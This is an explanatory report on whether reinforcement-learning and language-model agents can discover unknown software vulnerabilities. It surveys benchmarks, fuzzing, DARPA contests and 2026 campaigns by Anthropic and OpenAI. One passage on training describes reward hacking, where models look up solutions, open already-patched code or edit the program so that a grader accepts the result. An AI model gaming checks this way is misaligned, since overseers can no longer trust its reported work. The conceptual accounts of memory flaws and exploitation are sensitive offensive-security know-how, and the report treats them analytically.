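# Can reinforcement-learning agents discover unknown software vulnerabilities, and what realistic training would that take?

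## What would it mean for a learning agent to find an unknown vulnerability?

Vulnerability discovery is the search for software flaws that an attacker could use. For decades people have done this by reading code, with help from tools that test programs automatically. AI agents now do it too. These agents are large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) with tools for reading files, running commands and seeing the results. They have found flaws that nobody had reported, some in software that experts had examined for years. Developers train the underlying models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. It is harder to say how much of the agents' ability comes from RL, or what it would take to train a model on discovery itself, and the answers depend on a few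 distinctions.

### Flaws, fixes and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its security rules forbid. NIST, the US government's standards agency, similarly defines it as a weakness that someone could use "to violate the system security policy".

Suppose a program prints name badges for a conference. It reserves memory for 20 characters and copies in whatever name a visitor types, without checking the length. Shorter names cause no problem, but the last ten characters of a 30-character name overwrite whatever the program stores next to that space. Most likely the program crashes. But if the neighbouring memory holds a record of who may open the organisers' files, the right ten characters could change that record. The missing length check is the vulnerability. The name that changes the record is an exploit, meaning an input or program that uses a vulnerability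 to gain access or control. A name that only crashes the program isn't an exploit, but it does prove that the flaw is real, and security researchers call such an input a proof of concept.

Overruns like this one are memory-safety flaws. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a large test of AI agents on security tasks, reports that such flaws account for more than 70% of the high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. They also suit automated research, because a developer can build a program with sanitizers, extra checks that stop it with an error report when it touches memory it should not. Many other vulnerabilities cause no crash. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where one user could delete another user's project because the code never checked whether the user had permission.

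A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers, so no fix exists. Usage is loose, and *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) applies the term to flaws unknown to whoever deploys the system. That class is wider, because developers may learn of a flaw before the people running their software do. A known vulnerability, or N-day, is one that somebody has already reported or fixed, whether or not every user has installed the fix. It can stay dangerous for some time. For a set of Firefox security fixes, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports a median gap of 19 days before the fix reached users in a release, and Firefox is fast by industry standards.

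The standard automatic method of finding flaws is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer would break the badge printer almost at once, since over-long text is an obvious input to try. It would do much worse if the printer skipped the length check only for hyphenated names on a second reprint, because random inputs seldom hit a combination like that. Someone reading the code might spot it. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes open-source projects continuously, and several tests of AI agents draw on its archive of fixed flaws.

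### Four tasks

Claims about what agents can do in security cover at least four different jobs.

| Task | What the agent starts with | What it must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Code and a description of a flaw in it | An input that triggers that flaw |
| Location | Code that the testers know to be flawed, without a description | The flaw |
| Discovery | Code that may or may not hold a flaw | A genuine flaw that nobody pointed to |
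| Exploitation | A flaw, often with an input that triggers it | A working exploit |

Reproducing a known vulnerability is easy to score, which is one reason so many results concern it. CyberGym contains 1,507 patched vulnerabilities from 188 projects. The agent receives the code from before the patch and a short description (median length 24 words), and must write an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one. In 2025 the best agents reproduced about 20% of them. By spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 83.1%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

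Much of the agent's success depends on being given a description of the flaw. When Wang and colleagues withheld it, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 triggered the intended flaw in 3.5% of cases, compared with roughly 9% when it had the description. The lower figure is not quite a discovery rate because, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Test*, CyberGym credits only the listed flaw, so an agent that finds a different genuine one scores nothing.

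BountyBench shows a similar drop between working from a description and working without one. Its 25 systems contain flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In the Detect task, an agent gets the code with no description and must write an attack that works on the flawed version and fails after a fix. In 2025, OpenAI's Codex agent, running the o3 model, succeeded on 12.5% of the flaws in up to three attempts. When given details of the flaw, the same agent exploited 47.5%. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that detected 44 of 46 BountyBench vulnerabilities. The best earlier result known to its authors was 20%. However, the newer measure counted written reports that matched the known flaw and did not require a working attack. The flaws had also been public for more than a year by then.

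Whether a model finds a known flaw depends partly on how much of the surrounding code it is given. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models looked for two flaws that Anthropic had already published, one in the operating system OpenBSD and one in its relative FreeBSD. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs when given the whole file, but identified at least two of the flaw's three components every time when given only the faulty function. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it in both settings. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that eight out of eight small or cheap models recognised the FreeBSD flaw once the testers had isolated the relevant code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AISLE's prompts contained hints, and that the OpenBSD prompt directed the model to the faulty operation.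 By then AISLE had published a follow-up, *System Over Model*, which reports that small models inside its scanning system can search a whole codebase without being told where to look. Semgrep and AISLE both sell security products, but their results are compatible. Recognising a flaw in a short excerpt is much easier than finding the right excerpt, which either a model or the system around it has to do.

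An agent searching for an unknown vulnerability doesn't know whether there is one to find, so it has to decide where to look, when to give up, and whether an oddity in the code is harmful. An agent that knows a file is faulty can keep looking until something fits. Even an agent that notices the relevant code can misjudge it. In one of Semgrep's runs, DeepSeek R1 mentioned every component of the OpenBSD flaw and then concluded that the code was safe. An agent that reproduces a known flaw may also be relying on memory, because models are trained on text from the internet, which includes descriptions and fixes of old flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for testing their model on zero-days, which cannot have been in its training data, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*.

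Shi and colleagues treat discovery as a combination of skills. An agent has to understand the code, work out which inputs the program will accept, build one, run it, and adjust based on the result. Their SWE-Test measures parts of this separately. In one mode, the agent must write an input that makes a real program take a particular branch, meaning one of the possible paths at a decision point in the code. In another, it has no target and spends 12 hours on each of 11 programs, trying to reach code that earlier fuzzing had not reached and recording any bugs it finds. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max hit 30% of the fixed targets when it had feedback but found no confirmed bugs in the open search, while Kimi-K2.6 hit 35% of the fixed targets and found four. The models differed more in the open search than on the fixed targets, but the bug counts are too small to rank them, and a bug is not necessarily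 a vulnerability.

Reproducing known vulnerabilities and finding unknown ones require some of the same skills. In the CyberGym experiments, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 at reproduction and also found more zero-days when the researchers let both search freely. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the reproduction score is a reasonable proxy for the ability to find unknown flaws. It may well be one for comparing models, but it gives little indication of how many unknown flaws a given model will find in a given program.

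Exploiting a vulnerability is a separate difficulty from finding it. In the Firefox study, Mythos Preview produced a crash for 14 of 18 fixed flaws and a working exploit for 8. A sister model, Opus 4.8, produced 11 crashes and 2 exploits. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 known vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggered it, so the agents did not have to find the flaws themselves. With standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited 157. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) graded the steps between reaching the faulty code and taking full control, using 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The publicly available models of May 2026 routinely crashed the engine, and several gained limited control of its memory, inside the sandbox that confines such damage. Only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, took full control, and it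 did so on a single flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public, took full control on 18.

An agent can be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues report that in early 2026 Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers of a cloud service apart, but could not build a working exploit for it. An agent may also exploit a flaw that it would never have found unaided. The four tasks are ordered by how far they depart from a known answer, and later tasks are not always harder.

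### How reinforcement learning changes a model

For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who work on building RL training. They describe the training as a loop with few parts. A task consists of a written objective and a grader, which is an automatic check or a judging model that scores each attempt. The environment is everything around the task that the model can act on, including the software, tools and rules. It is often packed into a container, a sealed-off bundle that runs the same way on any machine.

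The badge printer could serve as a small training task. The model receives the source code and an instruction to find an input that crashes the program. It makes 64 separate attempts, or rollouts. In each one it reads code, reasons in text, runs commands and finally submits a name. The grader enters each name into the printer and assigns a reward of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If six rollouts succeed, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make the kinds of steps that occurred in those six slightly more likely. The process then repeats on other tasks. This training doesn't require anyone to show the model a correct solution, but it does require a grader that can recognise one, which is seriously difficult to supply for flaws that nobody knows about.

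This kind of learning depends on differences between attempts. If all 64 rollouts succeed, or all 64 fail, the algorithm can't tell better steps from worse ones, so the weights don't improve. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A flaw hard enough to have escaped every earlier search may be too hard for the agent to find even that often.

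The loop also rewards anything the grader accepts, including results its designer did not intend. Earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking. In programming tasks, models have looked up the solution or opened later versions of the code that already contained the developers' fix. A poorly designed grader for the badge printer would accept a crash that the model had caused by editing the printer's code. ExploitBench, which is a test rather than a training course, guards against this by letting the agent alter and rebuild its own copy of the program but running each submission on an untouched copy.

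An environment can be used for testing as well as training. Training uses the scores to update the agent's weights, which the tests described above did not do.

The scaffold is the program that connects the model to the environment and gives it tools, instructions and memory. It can matter as much as the model. On SWE-Test's fixed targets with feedback, GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% inside Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold and 10.0% inside the Terminus 2 scaffold. An agent can therefore find more flaws because the software around its model has improved, without any further training.

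### Learning before the search or during it

The question of whether a learning agent can find unknown vulnerabilities can be read in two ways. In one reading, a developer trains a model with RL, stops training, and then has the finished model search for vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues did this by placing a program and its source code in an isolated container and giving Mythos Preview a short instruction to find a security vulnerability. The model could read, run and test the code until it either wrote a report or concluded that there was no bug, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. Developers have used RL on mathematics and coding tasks since OpenAI's o1, so a model described as "RL-trained" may or may not have practised on security tasks.

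On the other reading, the agent keeps learning while it searches. Training would update the model's weights after each attempt on the target program, based on the reward that attempt earned. After a month on one browser, the agent should be better at searching it than on the first day.

Feedback during a run can improve an agent's results without training the model, so it is easy to mistake for learning. When Shi and colleagues let agents check how close an input had come to its target, the average pass rate across seven models rose from 19.3% to 36.4%. The agents adjusted their inputs within a run, but their weights did not change. A new run would start from the same model and keep nothing from earlier runs except any notes the scaffold had saved.

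Nearly all the evidence available in late 2026 concerns models that had finished training before the search began. To learn during the search, an agent would need a reward from the program it is examining, and no one has a list of that program's flaws. Partly for that reason, SWE-Test's open search scores agents on how much new code they reach, but an agent can reach a lot of new code without finding a flaw in it.

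## What could automated tools and learning agents find before 2026?

The idea of scoring a search by how much new code it reaches comes from fuzzing. Most modern fuzzers start with a few valid inputs, alter them at random, and keep any altered version that makes the program run code it had not run before. The next round starts from the versions that were kept. Fuzzing doesn't require an understanding of the program, but it does require a harness, a short piece of code that feeds each input to the part of the program under test. For years people wrote harnesses by hand.

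### Fuzzing at scale

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, reported that the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day across 47 projects. By then it had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page lists over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects as of May 2025. Automated tools were therefore finding thousands of unknown vulnerabilities well before language models could help.

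A fuzzer can only find flaws in code that its harness reaches. It may also miss a flaw in a line it has reached, because the same line can behave differently under other settings. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes using language models to write new harnesses, correct those that failed to compile, and sort the resulting crashes. The new harnesses covered 370,000 more lines of code in 272 projects and led to the discovery of 26 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Those projects had already been through hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One of the flaws, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades. Another was in a function that a human-written harness already tested. In all of these cases, the fuzzer still did the searching, using harnesses the models had written.

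### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a hacking contest between machines. DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) describes almost ten hours of play in which seven systems searched custom software that no one had analysed before. They received compiled programs without source code. Each system had to find flaws, write exploits that worked against its rivals' copies, and repair its own. The referee checked that a repaired program still worked and hadn't slowed down, then gave the repair to the other systems, which could study it and try to get round it. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, explains that his team's winning system, Mayhem, might leave a flaw in place if the repair slowed the program by more than 5%.

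The target software was artificial and ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest. According to *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016), by the security company Trail of Bits, DECREE had no threads, no shared memory and only seven system calls, which are the requests a program can make of its operating system. Linux has several hundred. Programmers working for the organisers had also put the flaws in deliberately. Trail of Bits still thought the programs a good test, because they included whole games and image processors, and because testers could score a tool against a list of known flaws. That list was incomplete. The contest archive, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records that the machines also fixed unintended flaws, which were real discoveries, though in programs that nobody used.

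Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution, a method that treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would send the program down a given path. Often, symbolic execution reached a promising part of the program and the fuzzer then found the flaw there. Mayhem then played against 14 human teams at the DEF CON hacker conference and came last, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, although it was ahead of some teams for two of the three days. Brumley attributed the loss to the fact that a machine looks only for the kinds of flaw it has been programmed to look for, while people invent new ones.

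Mayhem's strength was testing large numbers of programs. In a separate study, Brumley's group ran it on all 37,391 programs in the Debian collection of Linux software and found 13,875 new bugs, at 28 cents per bug. Only 250 of the resulting exploits would have given an attacker a command prompt. The DECREE programs later became a standard test set for fuzzing research, including some of the first work with RL.

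### Learning which input to try

Brumley explains that Mayhem had to divide its computing time among programs, and that it made sense to give more to those that kept yielding bugs. Choosing where to put effort based on past results is the kind of decision RL can learn. Researchers tried using RL inside fuzzers from about 2019, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis*, a systematic review by Caro Vásquez, Figueroa Flores and Marquez Ortega (2026).

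A fuzzer repeatedly chooses which saved input to alter and how to alter it. An ordinary fuzzer makes many of these choices at random. In a typical RL version, the agent sees which code the last input reached, picks an alteration from a fixed list, and earns a reward if the new input reaches new code or causes a crash. When fuzzing the badge printer from the previous section, such an agent might learn that lengthening names earns a reward more often than swapping letters. About six of the studies in the review use a simpler method, the multi-armed bandit, which treats the options like slot machines with unknown payouts. It tries them all, then favours those that have worked best while still testing the others occasionally.

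Researchers used similar agents to choose attack payloads, for example by selecting which bits to flip in messages to industrial controllers. Others trained agents to pick attacks in simulated networks such as Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, where the designers had put in every flaw themselves. Most of these agents were small programs that could not read code. But many of the fuzzing agents kept learning during the search, which later language-model agents mostly do not do.

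Learning agents have shown limited results. Caro Vásquez and colleagues found 21 peer-reviewed studies, of which 15 concern fuzzing and only three train an agent to detect vulnerabilities directly. One group reported finding bugs roughly 30% faster than random selection, which is a weak baseline. In one of the three detection studies, the agent makes a single decision about whether code is flawed and earns a point if it matches the label in a dataset. Caro Vásquez and colleagues point out that this is ordinary supervised learning, and they conclude that RL does not beat supervised detectors at classifying functions. Few of the 21 studies test an agent on projects it did not train on, and few release their code. Many use their own test programs, so no one can compare the results.

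The reviewers call detection by RL "technically plausible, although not yet mature". That seems fair for the studies they examined, but only one of them trains a model to write code, in that case software tests. The review therefore has little bearing on the language-model agents that have since surpassed this work.

### The first finds by language models

In October 2024 Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google's Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind, found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software.

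The Big Sleep team narrowed the search before its agent began. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent a change with instructions to look for related problems that might remain. The agent, running Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a flaw only loosely connected to that change. This counts as discovery by the definitions used here, since nobody had known of the flaw.

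Fuzzers had missed this flaw partly because of their setup. OSS-Fuzz's harness left out the SQLite extension that contained it, and another harness used an older version of the code. The team then fuzzed a suitable build for 150 CPU-hours and still did not find the flaw. Even so, Google Project Zero thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The agent's next well-known find was another memory flaw in SQLite, which Google announced in July 2025. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025) reports that Big Sleep identified it before attackers could use it.

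The best record of how unreliable such searches were comes from one person working without an agent. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan described sending OpenAI's o3 model code from ksmbd, a Linux kernel component that shares files over a network. The model had no tools, so it could not run the code. Heelan had already found one flaw in ksmbd by hand and wanted to know if o3 could find it too. The flaw was a use-after-free, meaning that the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it.

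Heelan first gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, including everything relevant to the flaw, and told it to look for use-after-free errors. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times and concluded 66 times that there was no bug. Heelan also counts 28 false alarms, but he does not explain why the figures add up to 102. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100 and Sonnet 3.5 in none.

Heelan then repeated the experiment with about 12,000 lines of code, and o3 found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. But another of its reports described a flaw that Heelan had not known about, in the code that handles a user logging off. Spotting it meant working out how two connections could share one session, and how one might release memory that the other was still using. Heelan also realized from the report that his proposed fix for the first flaw was not enough.

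Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. That ratio would be less of a burden with a fuzzer, which produces an input that makes the program crash. A report from o3 contained only an argument that a bug existed, so someone who knew the code had to read it and decide whether it was right.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran another contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's paper, describes the 2016 contest as a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture". The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source projects, with their source code, and gave the teams access to commercial language models. At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). They also found one real bug, in SQLite, which prompted the Big Sleep team to choose SQLite for its own test.

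For the final in August 2025, seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Most of the flaws planted for them to find were new ones modelled on old vulnerabilities, so that the language models could not simply recall them from training. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java projects and six in C projects. The maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the contest, counts 25 real flaws in ten projects, with at least one found by every team.

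DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task. Programme manager Andrew Carney's award slides, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, show that this figure covers one successful submission, which could be a patch or a verdict on somebody else's alert, so it isn't the cost of finding a vulnerability. The teams spent $359,000 in all, $82,000 of it on language models. Dividing the total by the 72 planted and real flaws in DARPA's count gives roughly $5,000 per flaw, though the money also paid for patches and for several teams finding the same flaws.

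It's harder to say how much the language models contributed. Zhang and colleagues ran plain fuzzing, with no AI, on the planted flaws three times, for up to six hours per harness. It found 34 of the 63, so just over half of the flaws did not require a language model. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated formats. The comparison slightly favors fuzzing, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses that they knew could reach a flaw.

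The contest systems found a further 22 planted flaws that plain fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this success to the language models, which could read the code, work out what format an input needed, and write one that passed the program's checks, but they did not test the components separately. In 15 of the 22 cases, the challenge also pointed to a recent code change, so the system had a rough location to search, much as Big Sleep had.

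Some failures were unrelated to finding flaws. One project, the network analyser Wireshark, produced about a terabyte of compiled files, which probably stalled two leading systems. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running.

### What still needed a person

At the end of 2025, people still did much of the preparation. The contest organisers supplied software with build instructions and harnesses, and they did not score five challenges that lacked harnesses. Zhang and colleagues list writing harnesses and handling unfamiliar build systems among the tasks for a future contest. Google had shown that language models could write some harnesses, but they could not do so reliably for every project. People also usually chose where to start the search. Heelan, for example, selected both the code and the type of flaw. By spring 2026,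 however, Claude Mythos Preview was searching whole programs given only a short instruction.

Discovery was also limited partly by a shortage of people to check the results. *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (Hasnain, 2024) quotes a 2024 Google post in which the OSS-Fuzz team hoped that crashes would eventually not need human review. The team suspected that more vulnerabilities than the 26 it had reported were "hiding in our results".

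Patches needed the same attention. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code repair the planted flaws, 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some hid the crash and left the flaw in place, and others changed what the program did. Two experts found the errors by reading the patches, which took a week of work. The best contest systems did better, but about one in six of Team Atlanta's patches was incorrect. For the real flaws, the organisers and two outside groups had to contact each project's maintainers privately and give them time to prepare a fix.

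## Which unknown vulnerabilities have AI agents found?

In 2026, agents began finding hundreds of unknown vulnerabilities, which made checking reports and patches a much bigger job. Earlier finds, such as Big Sleep's flaw in SQLite, were mostly single flaws in code that people had chosen for the agents to search. The newer agents searched whole operating systems, browsers and programming languages with far less direction. Anthropic and OpenAI ran the largest searches with their own models, so most of the published figures come from the companies themselves.

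### Anthropic's search with Claude Mythos Preview

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told a security conference in 2026 that he had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to find several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Attackers could have exploited these flaws over a network, and one had gone unnoticed for 23 years, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. Like the flaw in the badge printer, they let data overrun the memory reserved for it. Carlini said he had never found a flaw of this kind before.

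In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues described vulnerabilities that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found in several weeks of searching. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train this general-purpose model to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published the same day, puts the total at thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company could describe only a few of them because developers had fixed fewer than 1% by then.

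The team searched by running many copies of the model, each on a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same bug. Another copy then screened the reports and dropped flaws that were real but unimportant. People chose the software, and hired experts checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to developers. In nearly every case, though, the model worked without human intervention from the opening instruction to the finished report. Some people with no formal security training asked it for a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight, and had a working exploit the next morning.

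The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls. The flaw was in the code that tracks which parts of a network transmission have arrived, and it let anyone who could connect to a machine crash that machine. The developer who added the code in November 1998 confirms in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) that it contained the flaw from the start. Anthropic ran about a thousand searches of OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total. The searches also produced several dozen less serious findings.

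FFmpeg, a library that many video services use to read and write video files, had a 16-year-old flaw. Its decoder for H.264, a common video format, could lose track of which parts of a picture belong together and write a few bytes outside the memory reserved for them. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a 2010 reorganisation of the code turned it into a vulnerability. According to Anthropic, fuzzers had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem. Carlini and colleagues don't rate the flaw as critical and think it would be hard to exploit. The search that found it took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. It also found several other important vulnerabilities, three of which FFmpeg's developers had fixed by the time of the report.

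Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel and combined them to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. The developers of all three systems have since fixed the flaws that Anthropic named.

### What the successful run cost

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because no one could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed. Anyone looking for that flaw would have had to pay for the other runs too.

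Even $20,000 isn't a reliable estimate of the cost of finding a flaw like this, because a second search of the same size could easily fail. If each of a thousand runs had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, the chance that they would all miss it would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The true odds are harder to work out because the runs worked on different files, and those that started far from the network code probably had almost no chance.

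The $20,000 also paid for the other findings, so the average cost was a few hundred dollars each. That covers only the runs, not the people who set up the search and checked its results, who included professional security contractors for the most serious reports.

### The comparison with earlier models

Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz collection. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, which are places where it can start testing a program. The team grades the worst crash the model can cause on a scale from 1 (an ordinary crash) to 5 (full control over what the program does next).

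Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, reached the first level in at least 150 cases, the second in about 100, and a higher level only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the first two levels and a handful at the third and fourth. It also took full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. All ten were fully patched, so the flaws were presumably unknown.

Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, and the gap was much wider for severe ones. Some of that gap reflects skill at exploiting flaws rather than finding them, because the grade depends on what the model manages to do with a flaw. The totals also count crashes, so a flaw reached through two entry points can be counted twice. The totals are still useful because both models had the same number of attempts at the same targets, which is rarely true of the bigger campaigns.

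### OpenAI's searches in the first half of 2026

OpenAI published its own results that June in *Patch the Planet* (2026), which describes how Trail of Bits engineers worked full-time with OpenAI's agents on 19 open-source projects. They found hundreds of security issues, and dozens of their patches had already been accepted.

These engineers had the agents do some of the preparation that people were still doing at the end of 2025. The engineers set and refined the goals, and the model GPT-5.5-Cyber set up fuzzing for dozens of entry points in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimates that this would ordinarily take people at least several weeks. The agents also looked for variants of old, published flaws, much as Big Sleep had done in SQLite. Trail of Bits reviewed every finding before passing it on, because the models still raised many false alarms.

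Separate searches covered operating systems and browsers. OpenAI's researchers did most of this work, with help from a security company called Calif.

| Target | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Hundreds of suspected flaws in over 30 million lines of code, 24 of them with exploits that raised a user's privileges |
| OpenBSD | A 23-year-old flaw that could give an ordinary user full control |
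| FreeBSD | 34 confirmed vulnerabilities, with seven demonstrations of a user gaining extra privileges |
| Chrome's V8 engine | Five exploitable vulnerabilities |
| Safari | More than ten exploitable vulnerabilities in about a week |
| Firefox | One vulnerability in the part that runs WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages |

The OpenBSD flaw was a use-after-free, the same kind of error Heelan had found in Linux with o3. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced its own OpenBSD results from a thousand runs. Those runs apparently missed this serious flaw, unless it was among the findings Anthropic hadn't yet described.

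Three of the five flaws in Chrome's V8, the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, had been in the code for only a few days when OpenAI found them, so the developers could fix them much sooner than usual. An agent that checks each new change as it arrives has less code to read than one that searches the whole engine, and it may catch a flaw before it reaches most users.

OpenAI's safety team came across the Firefox flaw while testing GPT-5.5. Mozilla fixed it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which security researchers attack widely used software. OpenAI says the fix led contestants to withdraw five of the six entries against Firefox. If so, some of them had probably found the same flaw and were keeping it for the contest. The flaw was a zero-day in that Mozilla didn't know about it, but the agent may not have been the first to find it.

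### Two flaws that turned up during a test

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also found unknown vulnerabilities while being tested on known ones. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench but might have seen the benchmark's vulnerabilities in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that had become public more recently, between June and August 2026. While working on those, Astra found two others that nobody had reported and used them in an exploit.

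OpenAI was still reporting the two flaws to V8's developers when it announced the result on September 1, so it didn't describe them. They are interesting mainly because they were found during a task that didn't call for finding new flaws, though doing so seems to have helped. V8 is also one of the most closely examined pieces of software in the world. A cost per flaw wouldn't be meaningful, because nobody set out to pay for a search.

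In a separate assessment, experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system that both had strong defences. It found unknown vulnerabilities in both. In the browser, it escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control. Experts led this work, so the results don't show what Astra would have found with a one-line instruction.

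Largely on this evidence, OpenAI gave Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model with this rating can, given the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". However, Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category of Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

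### The PHP flaws

The find with the widest consequences was a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used on nearly 70% of websites. PHP's developers released fixes on October 21, 2026. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an attacker could have used the flaws to take over a web server without a password, then steal information or change the site. Officials in several countries, including the United States and Japan, urged companies to install the fix or consider taking their sites offline. Some sites, including the forum 4chan and certain Wikipedia services, went offline while their owners updated them.

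AI played a smaller part in this than some headlines suggested. The headline of Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) credits AI with both flaws. According to an October post from OpenAI, also called *Patch the Planet*, Calif identified one critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz, another security company, independently found and reported both. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) also credits the model with only one, and cites experts who stress the importance of human judgement and guidance. It would be fairest to call this a discovery by specialists using an agent, which is quite different from Anthropic's overnight searches.

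It is also slightly unclear how unknown the flaws were. Sabin writes that both had existed for decades. But according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, a two-year-old bug had stumped human developers, and researchers with AI help turned it into working exploits in two weeks. Both accounts could be right if the faulty code was decades old and somebody first noticed the bug two years ago. In that case, part of the discovery was realising that the bug was a dangerous vulnerability. That would still count as finding something new, because a developer who sees only an odd bug has no reason to treat it as an emergency.

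According to Constantin, OpenAI also says that AI found the problem before attackers did. Nobody can be sure of that, because the flaw may have existed for decades and a careful attacker would have kept quiet about it. Wiz researchers said that exploiting the flaws took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", which makes earlier use less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Most of the effort seems to have come after the discovery. OpenAI spent two months working with PHP's maintainers, the internet company Cloudflare, Wiz and others to prepare fixes and protections before the discovery became public. Whatever the model cost to run, that figure would leave out nearly all of this work.

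### The Linux kernel run

OpenAI reported the largest single result so far in *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, 2026. It describes what OpenAI calls an autonomous system of agents, which searches for vulnerabilities, tests them, tries to exploit them and writes patches. In one run on the Linux kernel, the system produced exploits and patches for 948 vulnerabilities, at a cost of $1.2 million.

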